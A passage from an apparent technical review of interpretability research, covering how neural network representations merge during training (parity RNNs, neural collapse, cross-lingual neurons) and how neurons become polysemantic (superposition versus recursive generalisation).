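These results may not hold for the largest current models. The feature studies cover models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 3 trillion for OLMo-1B. Most other developers also don't publish checkpoints from early enough in training to test this. Aoyama and colleagues point out that OLMo's first checkpoint after the start of training comes at 4 billion tokens, by which time induction heads have probably formed.

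## How two representations merge into one

If a feature is present at one checkpoint and missing from the next, the network may have lost it, or it may have begun to represent two things in the same way, which is called merging. Researchers have demonstrated merging in image classifiers and in small recurrent networks, where they can list every internal state. Some representations in large language models grow more alike during training, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that any two of them have merged.

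### Merging and three changes that resemble it

Two representations have merged if the network distinguished them at an earlier checkpoint but not at a later one. At the earlier checkpoint, a probe should be able to tell them apart, and removing one should leave behaviour that depends on the other mostly intact. At the later checkpoint, the difference between them should be no larger than measurement noise, and removing either should do the same damage to the behaviours that depended on each. Distances between unrelated representations must not have shrunk by the same proportion, since that would mean the whole space had shrunk.

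Two features can share a neuron without merging. Suppose three neurons have activations (1, 1, 0) for cats and (1, 0, 1) for cars. The first neuron alone would suggest that the features had merged, but the other two still distinguish them. Neurons often respond to several features when a network has more features to represent than neurons, so a test for merging has to compare activations across all the neurons.

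A network can also build a new feature from two old ones. A later layer might compute ReLU(dog + wolf) and respond to both animals alike. If the separate dog and wolf features remain in the earlier layer, and the network still uses them to name the animal, it has added a third concept and kept the original two. Ablating each old feature at the later checkpoint would test whether it still has its own effect.

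Finally, apparent merging can come from hedging in a small sparse autoencoder, which might use one latent for both "Monday" and "Tuesday" even though the network keeps them apart. A probe trained directly on the activations would show that they are separate.

### A recurrent network that learns parity

Van Rossem and Saxe's *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the most complete account of merging. They studied a *recurrent neural network*, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a single vector, its *hidden state*, after each symbol. The network's task was to compute the parity of a string of zeros and ones, outputting 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd.

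Two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", are enough to track whether the number of 1s is even or odd. A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. A machine with a limited list of states and fixed rules for moving between them is a *finite automaton*.

The network had 100 hidden units and was trained on all sequences up to length 10. After each pass through the data, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from the network, counting two hidden states as the same if the distance between them was below 1% of the standard deviation of all the states. If two sequences lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network must treat them identically whatever symbols follow.

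At first, the small random weights produced only a few distinct states. The network then developed a complete tree with a separate state for every sequence, or 2,047 states including the one before any input. For example, 1011 and 0111 had different states, although both contain three ones. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until every symbol led from one existing state to another, so an eleventh symbol took the network to a state it could already handle. The loss on longer sequences dropped suddenly at all lengths at once, and the network was still correct on sequences of 10,000 symbols.

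The average distance between states never decreased during training, so a general contraction can't explain the mergers. The final automaton had far more than two states, but a standard algorithm that combines equivalent states reduced it to exactly the two-state machine. The network therefore generalised without merging every equivalent pair. It only had to merge enough of them to make the number of states finite.

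### Why gradient descent pulls states together

Two states can merge even though the loss doesn't reward a network for having fewer states. Van Rossem and Saxe propose an explanation based on continuity, which means that nearby states produce nearby outputs. Suppose the states for 1011 and 0111 are close together and both should produce an output of 1, but the network outputs 1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Moving the second state towards the first brings its output closer to 1, so gradient descent tends to move it that way. Gradient descent can also correct the error by making the output less sensitive to the difference between the states. Both happen at once, and whether the states merge depends on which finishes first.

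Their model describes two states that are close enough for the output to be roughly linear between them. It ignores the architecture and lets gradient descent adjust the states and the output map directly, at effective learning rates $1/\tau_h$ and $1/\tau_y$. Let $s$ be the squared distance between the states. Let $r$ be the output sensitivity, which is the squared difference between their outputs divided by $s$, averaged over the $N$ ways in which the training data continue the two sequences. Then

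$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\frac{w}{2\tau_h}, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac{w}{2N\tau_y}$$

where $w$ is the average of $\lVert dy\rVert^2 - dy\cdot dy^*$, with $dy$ the difference between the two outputs and $dy^*$ the difference between their targets. Since $s$ and $r$ change in a fixed proportion, the quantity $s - (N\tau_y/\tau_h)\,r$ stays constant throughout training. Its value can be calculated from the starting distance $s_0$ and the starting sensitivity $r_0$:

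$$A_{\text{high}} = s_0 - \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,r_0, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = \sqrt{\frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,\langle\lVert dy^*\rVert^2\rangle}$$

The second quantity, $A_{\text{low}}$, measures how much the targets differ. Training settles when the outputs differ by as much as the targets do, which means that $rs = \langle\lVert dy^*\rVert^2\rangle$. Combining this with the constant quantity gives a quadratic equation for $s$, and the stable solution is

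$$s_{\text{final}} = \tfrac12 A_{\text{high}} + \sqrt{\tfrac14 A_{\text{high}}^2 + A_{\text{low}}^2}$$

The final distance is zero, and the states merge, when $A_{\text{low}} = 0$ and $A_{\text{high}} < 0$. In other words, the two sequences must have the same targets after every continuation, and the states must start close together relative to how sensitive the output is. Here are three cases with $N\tau_y/\tau_h = 4$:

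| Squared starting distance | Output sensitivity | Mean squared target difference | $A_{\text{high}}$ | Final squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.99 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.99 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the top row, the squared distance only has to fall by 0.01 to reach zero. The sensitivity falls by a quarter as much, from 0.5 to 0.4975, so the states merge while the output is still almost as sensitive to their difference as it was at the start. The middle row has the same start but different targets, so $A_{\text{low}} = 2$ and the states end up about 1.11 apart, eleven times their initial distance. In the bottom row, the sensitivity reaches zero when the squared distance is still 0.6, a distance of about 0.77. After that, nothing pushes the states together. The network gives the right answer for both, and its output no longer depends on the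 remaining difference, which a probe could still read.

### How well the theory fits

The starting distance depends on the weights. If they are small, each symbol that two sequences share shrinks the distance between their states by some factor $G$ below 1. Let $m$ be the length of the shorter sequence and $n$ the length of the shortest continuation. The merger condition then becomes roughly

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

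for a constant $C$ that depends on the architecture. With $G = 0.5$ and $n = 0$, the right-hand side is $4N$ for sequences of two symbols and $256N$ for sequences of eight. Longer sequences should therefore merge more easily, and mergers should require small starting weights and enough data.

The experiments confirmed these predictions. Only pairs above a certain length merged. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the starting weights and the amount of data, accuracy on 100-symbol sequences jumped from chance to 100% across a sharp boundary, even though every network fit its training data.

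They also report that all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output. This is weaker support for the mechanism than it seems, because if an odd and an even sequence shared a state, the network would get at least one of them wrong, and its near-zero training loss rules that out. The length threshold and the sharp boundary are more informative, because a network could fit the training data without either.

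The simple model doesn't explain why the tree forms first. In the model, two states with the same targets never move apart, but in the network many such pairs moved apart before merging. The state for a longer sequence depends on more applications of the same weights, so one update can move it further than it moves the state for a shorter sequence. An extended model with unequal learning rates reproduced the early separation. In the network, pairs were also more likely to separate when their sequences differed more in length.

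Similar mergers occurred in networks trained on randomly generated automata with up to seven states and in networks that used tanh instead of ReLU. Earlier, in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) found that automata extracted from recurrent networks trained on six simple formal languages tended to shrink as training continued.

The results for transformers are less clear. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction, which is similar to the addition task used to study grokking. The number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, as in the parity network, but the hidden states showed no clear merging. The counts also depended heavily on the cutoff for treating two states as the same. A much larger or smaller cutoff gave either one state or the maximum number throughout training.

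### Neural collapse

Image classifiers can merge their representations of everything in a class. When a classifier gets all its training images right, its loss is still above zero, because it could be more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens if training continues beyond this point. They trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven datasets, and found four changes in the last layer before the output:

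- The activations for all training images in a class converge to the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- The output weights for each class line up with its average.
- The network's decision becomes a choice of the nearest class average.

Together, these changes are called *neural collapse*. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two class averages approaches $-1/(C-1)$. For three classes this is −0.5, so the averages point 120 degrees apart and form the same triangle that appears in superposition. For ten classes it is about −0.11.

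The convergence within each class is a form of merging. Researchers measure it by dividing the variance within classes by the variance between them. If two class averages lie at −2 and 2 on a line, and every image lies 1 away from its class average, the ratio is 0.25. If every image lies 0.1 away, the ratio falls to 0.0025.

Testing whether the angles are equal requires measuring how much they vary. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that any $K$ vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average pairwise cosine of exactly $-1/(K-1)$. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have an average cosine of −1/3, even though some pairs are at right angles and others are opposite. The average is therefore no evidence of collapse, but Papyan and colleagues also found that the spread of the angles shrank, which is evidence.

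Collapse depends on both weight decay and the optimiser. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that too little or too much weight decay prevents it, and cites a proof that collapse requires weight decay when the loss is squared error. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical evidence that collapse can't emerge under AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update. The parity network merged its states without any weight decay, so the two kinds of merging may have different causes.

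### What collapse discards and what it leaves

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) shows that a standard image classifier's activations for each category collapsed toward a single point on training images but not on test images. A network that maps its training photographs of cats to a shared point may therefore map a new photograph of a cat elsewhere. Larger training sets brought the test images closer to collapse but weakened collapse on the training images. Much of neural collapse therefore reflects how the network fits its training images rather than a single representation of the whole category.

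Collapse also removes distinctions that other tasks need. Hui and colleagues found that more collapse made the last layer less useful for a new task. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of a small vision transformer. After transfer to eight other datasets, the more collapsed layer had an average error of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% for the less collapsed one. But the more collapsed layer was better at detecting images unlike those in training, with an error of 83.2% compared with 90.9%. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says that features learned only for classification lose much of the information needed to divide an image into regions, fill in missing parts or generate new images.

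Even so, activations that appear to have collapsed can retain distinctions within a class. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) combined the ten classes of an image dataset into five, for instance by giving airplanes and dogs the same label. The trained network's activations formed five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. Yang and colleagues separated these without using the original labels, trained a linear classifier on the result, and recovered the ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

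In this experiment, the representations of airplanes and dogs became very similar but did not fully merge. A low variance ratio shows that differences within a class are small compared with those between classes, but they may still exist. The 1% cutoff in the parity study also allows for small differences between merged states. However, that network processed thousands of symbols without error, which suggests that any remaining differences didn't matter, since they could otherwise have grown and caused errors.

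Yang and colleagues also found that clusters based on the images formed before those based on the labels. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, saw a similar order in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In one language, each input combined a shade of red or blue with a variant of one of four shapes, and each of the eight colour–shape combinations had its own label. Early in training, the network represented red circles more like red squares than like blue squares. With enough capacity and training time, this similarity faded as collapse brought inputs with the same label together and moved the network towards separating all eight labels equally.

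### Why whole contexts rarely merge in language models

A language model is also a classifier if the next token counts as the label, but it doesn't merge all contexts that precede the same token. Abrahao measured the variance of activations in 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was among contexts with the same next token. In the other, GPT-2 XL, which had unusual geometry, it was 69%.

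The reason is that a model has to predict a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities depend on the context. Suppose a category contains only "is" and "are", and let $q$ be the probability of "are" given that one of the two comes next. Abrahao proves that the variance $D$ of the activations within such a category satisfies

$$D \geq \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I$$

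where $\bar q$ is the average of $q$, $R$ limits the length of the difference between the two tokens' output weights, and $I$ is the information in nats that the context gives about the choice. If $q$ is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, then $I$ is about 0.37. With $R = 1$, the variance must be at least 1.47. If the context told the model nothing about the choice, the bound would be zero and these contexts could merge.

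The proof covers only categories of two tokens. The bound is also loose. Across 286 pairs of tokens, the variance it directly constrains was typically about 21 times the minimum. But the proof leads to the same conclusion as the parity model, where states with different targets can't merge. Two contexts in natural text rarely require exactly the same predictions for everything that might follow.

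The Pythia models do not move steadily towards collapse during training. The share of activation variance that lies between broad categories of next token jumped at steps 32–64 and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. It fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, then partly recovered in four of six model sizes. These measurements cover whole activations, so individual features within them could still merge.

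### The best candidate in a language model

Words with the same meaning in different languages are good candidates for merging, because a model could save space by giving them one representation. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", through the training of the multilingual model BLOOM-560M. For each concept and language, they ranked MLP neurons by how well their activations separated sentences containing the concept from sentences without it.

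The lists of the top 500 neurons for a concept became more alike across languages during training. By the end, any two languages shared about one sixth of these neurons, or roughly 83. The model has about 100,000 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 500 would share two or three. Most of the overlap was in the middle layers. Probes also became less accurate at identifying the language of a text from the early and middle layers.

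The researchers then set the top 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, the neurons found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, they mostly made it write in English, still about earthquakes or related subjects. So by then, the neurons could steer the model towards a concept in a language other than the one used to find them.

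This is good evidence of convergence, but five sixths of the neurons on each list were still different. The switch to English might also partly reflect the model's tendency to write in its most common languages. Neurons found with Swahili sentences never led to Swahili text. The intervention also doesn't show how the shared representation arose. The Spanish and English representations might have moved toward each other, or a new one might have formed while the old ones faded.

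The overlap doesn't always increase steadily. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) also used BLOOM checkpoints and found that it dropped severely at various points, especially in smaller models. Similarity between translations can also be misleading when unrelated sentences are similar too. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) describes models trained on Finnish and English whose representations all seemed to be squeezed into a small region. If translations have a cosine similarity of 0.95 but unrelated sentences have 0.93, the 0.95 is weak evidence of shared meaning.

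A convincing demonstration of merging would compare two checkpoints. At the earlier one, the Spanish and English representations of "earthquake" should have different directions, and removing either should mainly affect predictions in its own language. At the later one, the two directions should differ no more than repeated measurements of a single direction do. Removing the direction found with Spanish text should then harm English predictions about earthquakes as much as removing the one found with English text, while directions for unrelated concepts stay distinct. Other parts of the activations would still encode the language of the text, since the model has to answer in the right language.

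Researchers would need intermediate checkpoints to tell whether the old representations converged or a new one replaced them. A crosscoder like the one Bayazit and colleagues used could help, because merging might appear as two latents whose decoder vectors gradually become parallel. But it might also appear as two latents that vanish and a third that forms, which looks the same as replacement. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the ablations at the intermediate checkpoints. Riemenschneider and Frank activated neurons but did not ablate any.

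## How one neuron comes to serve several meanings

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called *polysemantic*. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. In one small model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

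For several years, most researchers explained neurons with several meanings by superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons stores unrelated features in the same ones. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this idea for image models in *Zoom In* (2020). In October 2026, Cammarata changed his mind, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a neuron starts with one trigger and adds related ones step by step, until its oldest and newest triggers look unrelated. Both accounts can fit the same trained neuron, so they are easier to tell apart by looking at how it changed during training.

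### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild it:

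$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The $i$th column of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, $I_i$ is the feature's importance, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants called biases. This is the network that arranged five features in a pentagon. Training can leave a feature out, give it its own dimension, or make it share dimensions with other features.

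The smallest case has two features and a single hidden number. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is present, and let the features have importances 1 and $I$, with $I \le 1$. The network can leave out the second feature by using $W = (1, 0)$. It then rebuilds the first feature perfectly and outputs the average value, $p/2$, for the second, so the expected loss is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$.

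Or it can give the features opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only one feature is present, ReLU removes the negative reading and the network rebuilds both values exactly. If both are present, each comes out too low by the smaller of the two values. With biases of zero, the expected loss is $(1+I)\,p^2/6$. Sharing is therefore better when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}$$

If the features are equally important, sharing the neuron gives the lower loss when each feature is present in less than 57% of inputs. If the second is a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 16%. The loss of each arrangement changes smoothly with $p$, but the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1 at the threshold. Elhage and colleagues call this a *phase change*. They trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and found the same kind of jump.

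Larger versions behaved similarly. Networks with 400 features and 30 hidden numbers stored more features as sparsity increased, but over a wide range of sparsity they stayed at about half a dimension per feature, with the features arranged in opposite pairs.

How features share space in the toy model depends partly on how often they occur together. Features that never occur together tend to get directions that interfere with each other, while features that usually occur together tend to get perpendicular ones. If there isn't enough room for two correlated features $a$ and $b$, the network collapses them into one direction, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and loses the difference between them. A shortage of room can therefore produce a broad category as well as a mixture of unrelated features.

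Elhage and colleagues also looked briefly at training and found that individual features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another, and that the loss dropped suddenly when they did. They did not settle whether a large network uses superposition from early in training or only once it has trouble fitting more features in.

### From shared directions to shared neurons

No nonlinear function acts on the hidden numbers in this model, so they aren't really neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several features, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. These results come from the best of 1,000 networks trained at each setting. The hidden ReLU also doesn't help with the task,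 and networks learn not to use it where possible.

Neurons in real networks also have to compute, and it is harder to show that networks compute in superposition than that they store features that way. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a network built by hand to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, and reports that a trained network partly used the same mechanism. Another toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage disappeared without the mixing.

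In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharing neurons harms performance. One of their networks had 32 inputs in eight groups of four, and had to detect whether all four inputs in at least one group were on. With eight neurons, it reached 78.7% accuracy. They then replaced each neuron with two that divided its input connections between them, kept the number of nonzero weights the same, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each group's inputs together and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

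The groups had nothing in common, so this network had been using the same neurons for unrelated features, which had made it less accurate. Extra neurons helped more as the number of groups increased, up to about 16, and helped more in networks with fewer neurons. Image classifiers improved as well. The experiment shows that crowding can force unrelated features to share neurons, but Kong and colleagues didn't test transformers, so it doesn't show how often this happens in a language model.

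### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds equally to both features. But the directions are perpendicular and there are as many dimensions as features, so there is no superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others: features that the network represents nonlinearly, and representations built by composition.

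In composition, each neuron stands for a part or property that several things share. One neuron might detect objects facing the camera, another metal and a third fur. The front of a car activates the first two, and the face of a dog activates the first and third. The first neuron responds to both cars and dogs because both are facing the camera, but a researcher who knew only the names of the objects might call it polysemantic. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread separates composition from superposition because they differ in how they generalise and in what later layers can compute from them.

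This distinction matters for the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues interpreted this as a way to store the car feature for later neurons to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination. The supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical, and they pass this on to the circuits for both cars and dogs, as 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind *Zoom In* described.

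高 also reinterprets the cat and car neuron. Researchers had studied it partly through *feature visualisation*, which adjusts an artificial image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. He reports that, because the training data contained many cats and dogs, these images picked up whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron. Under a method that stays closer to how real images activate it, the neuron seems to detect V shapes. Foxes' faces, jets of flame, car fronts and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round objects suppress it.

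"V shape" is a better explanation than "cats and cars" if it predicts the neuron's response to new images. V-shaped objects that are neither animals nor vehicles should activate the neuron, and cat faces photographed at angles that hide the V should activate it less. Such predictions are needed because almost any set of images fits some description.

### How a neuron grows

Cammarata calls a neuron's growth into related meanings *recursive generalisation*. In his main example, from a language model, a neuron first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also detected "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", the phrase "diy" stands for. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself", but each step is easy to follow.

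Gradient descent plausibly produces such steps because they reuse what a neuron has already learned. Once a neuron responds to "diy", its output can help predict the words that tend to come next, such as those about tools and home repairs. Similar words follow "do it yourself", so the neuron only has to learn to respond to that phrase, whereas a new neuron would have to learn both the trigger and the output. This explains the second step better than the first, because "iy" appears in many words that have nothing to do with repairs.

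The evidence from training comes mostly from image models. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, which still produced confusing late layers, and followed the least understandable neurons he could find. They had come to respond to things related to what they already detected. This is more convincing than a few clean examples would be, because he chose difficult neurons. But he also proposed the theory and judged whether the steps were related, and a long enough chain of steps can link almost anything. 高 gives an example in which a neuron first responds to rapeseed flowers, then also to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli.

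Cammarata blames the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools for studying it. When he used later improvements to the architecture but kept the model size and training data the same, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks used one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. He found no size at which the network switched to combining unrelated things in one neuron.

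The essay describes itself as informal and as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in showing that researchers can understand neural networks, but he is withdrawing evidence that he helped make famous.

### Ten neurons in place of 480

高 reports that Cammarata also tried to force superposition by cutting layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The architecture has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass the layer. If networks respond to a severe shortage of neurons by combining unrelated features, the ten neurons should have been very hard to interpret.

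All ten were understandable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced a more detailed set. This test, the most direct in the essay, is evidence against the idea that crowding always produces arbitrary mixtures.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the toy model, which also predicts broad categories under some conditions. In that model, superposition helps only when features are rare enough. Curves and circles appear in many photographs, so the features of an early layer may be too common for superposition to help. If some of them also occur together, the toy model would merge them into a single direction, much like the neuron for curves and rings. Repeating the experiment in a layer that represents rare things, such as individual dog breeds or the names of people, would be a harder test of Cammarata's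 claim.

### Neurons in current language models

Earlier studies of neurons in language models were discouraging. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

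A neuron's *poles* are the positive and negative sides of its activation. A ReLU neuron has only a positive pole, but neurons in many newer models pass one weighted sum through a smooth function similar to ReLU, then multiply the result by a second weighted sum. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign may have its own meaning. Counting poles separately can therefore make a neuron with two unrelated meanings look like two units with one meaning each.

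The 90% figure also depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. One neuron responds to the Titanic, but also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the number as precise. The tools also introduce errors in both directions. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations turned out to predict that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only earlier text.

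Evidence that neurons might be good units after all had already appeared in January, when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using MLP neurons as using sparse autoencoders. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. It isn't an independent check, because Cammarata is a coauthor and the others also work for Goodfire.

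The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would be an increase of 0.058 nats, enough to lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. Weak activations therefore contribute little relative to their number, which gives some support to judging a neuron by its strong activations.

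Tigges and colleagues then traced what made each neuron fire and how later neurons used its output, and grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, which a language model used to tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as vague as "ships" would separate a Titanic neuron's texts from most others. In a harder test, the model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

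*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output rather than what activates them. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts have little in common, but the neuron contributes the word "John" in both.

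In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is evidence against a strong form of superposition. If the same neuron wrote to both a cat feature and a car feature, it would add some "car" whenever it fired for a cat, and other neurons would have to cancel it. However, a neuron's unwanted contribution might be too small to notice on its own, even if many such contributions added up.

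Both groups therefore changed what counts as one meaning. Tigges and colleagues treat a meaning as a role in the network's computation, while Shone and Dunlap treat it as an effect on the output. By either standard, the "John" neuron could count as having one meaning. It is still polysemantic when judged by what makes it fire, which is mainly what recursive generalisation tries to explain.

The results also depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, and random patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. If a neuron's unrelated triggers occur mostly in unusual text, testing it on ordinary documents will make it seem to have fewer meanings than it does.

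### Larger models need a smaller share but more neurons

The 2.9% result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study held the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The number rose in every family of ordinary, or dense, models:

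| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function, since a larger model might detect more things about each token and use a separate neuron for each. But they also show that a model with understandable neurons can still be very hard to understand, because explaining a single prediction might involve hundreds of thousands of them.

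The study also found that the Goodfire measurement made the model look sparser than it is, because Tigges and colleagues left untouched an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens, since an ordinary clustering algorithm produced almost the same effect. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and plans a separate study to test the 90% estimate.

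### Superposition in the residual stream but not in neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer that is using its full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons.

One reason is that the residual stream needs compression more, since neurons in all the layers write to it and it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Another is noise. Suppose a neuron reads one feature from the stream while 100 others are active, and each overlaps with it by 0.05 in a random direction. The errors partly cancel and typically add up to 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, compared with a signal of 1. If the neurons were also in superposition and added an independent error of the same size, the total would rise to about 0.71. A network could use extra neurons to correct these errors, but Linsefors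 thinks this is probably not worthwhile.

She also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into simpler components. It found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP blocks, whereas superposition would lead us to expect more components than neurons. This evidence depends on whether the method finds all of the components.

Other researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread about a one-layer language model, describe features as in superposition in the MLP output and then more densely in the residual stream. The disagreement is therefore mainly about neurons. Even if Cammarata is right about them, researchers may still need sparse autoencoders or similar methods to study the residual stream.

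### Two predictions about a neuron's history

Apart from Cammarata, the participants in the 2026 dispute mostly studied finished models, but the two explanations differ more in what they predict about training:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| New triggers | Can be unrelated to existing ones, especially if they rarely occur together | Have something in common with an existing trigger |
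| Intermediate triggers | Unnecessary | Appear before the more distant ones |
| Effect of fewer neurons | More sharing between unrelated features, if they are rare | Broader categories |

Researchers could test the first two predictions by following neurons through closely spaced checkpoints. They could pick neurons at random from those with two apparently unrelated triggers at the end of training, then run the same texts through every checkpoint to see when each trigger appeared. They would also need the checkpoint at step 0, because random starting weights make every neuron respond weakly to an arbitrary mixture of things, and an odd trigger could be left over from the start.

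People easily find connections after the fact, which makes it hard to judge whether a neuron's meanings are really related. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The two words share an ending, and tornadoes occur in Colorado, so either fact could be used to explain how the neuron developed. To control for this, researchers could mix real histories with false ones assembled from the triggers of other neurons in the same layer, then ask raters who don't know which is which to judge how well each step follows from the last. If recursive generalisation is right, the real histories should score clearly higher.

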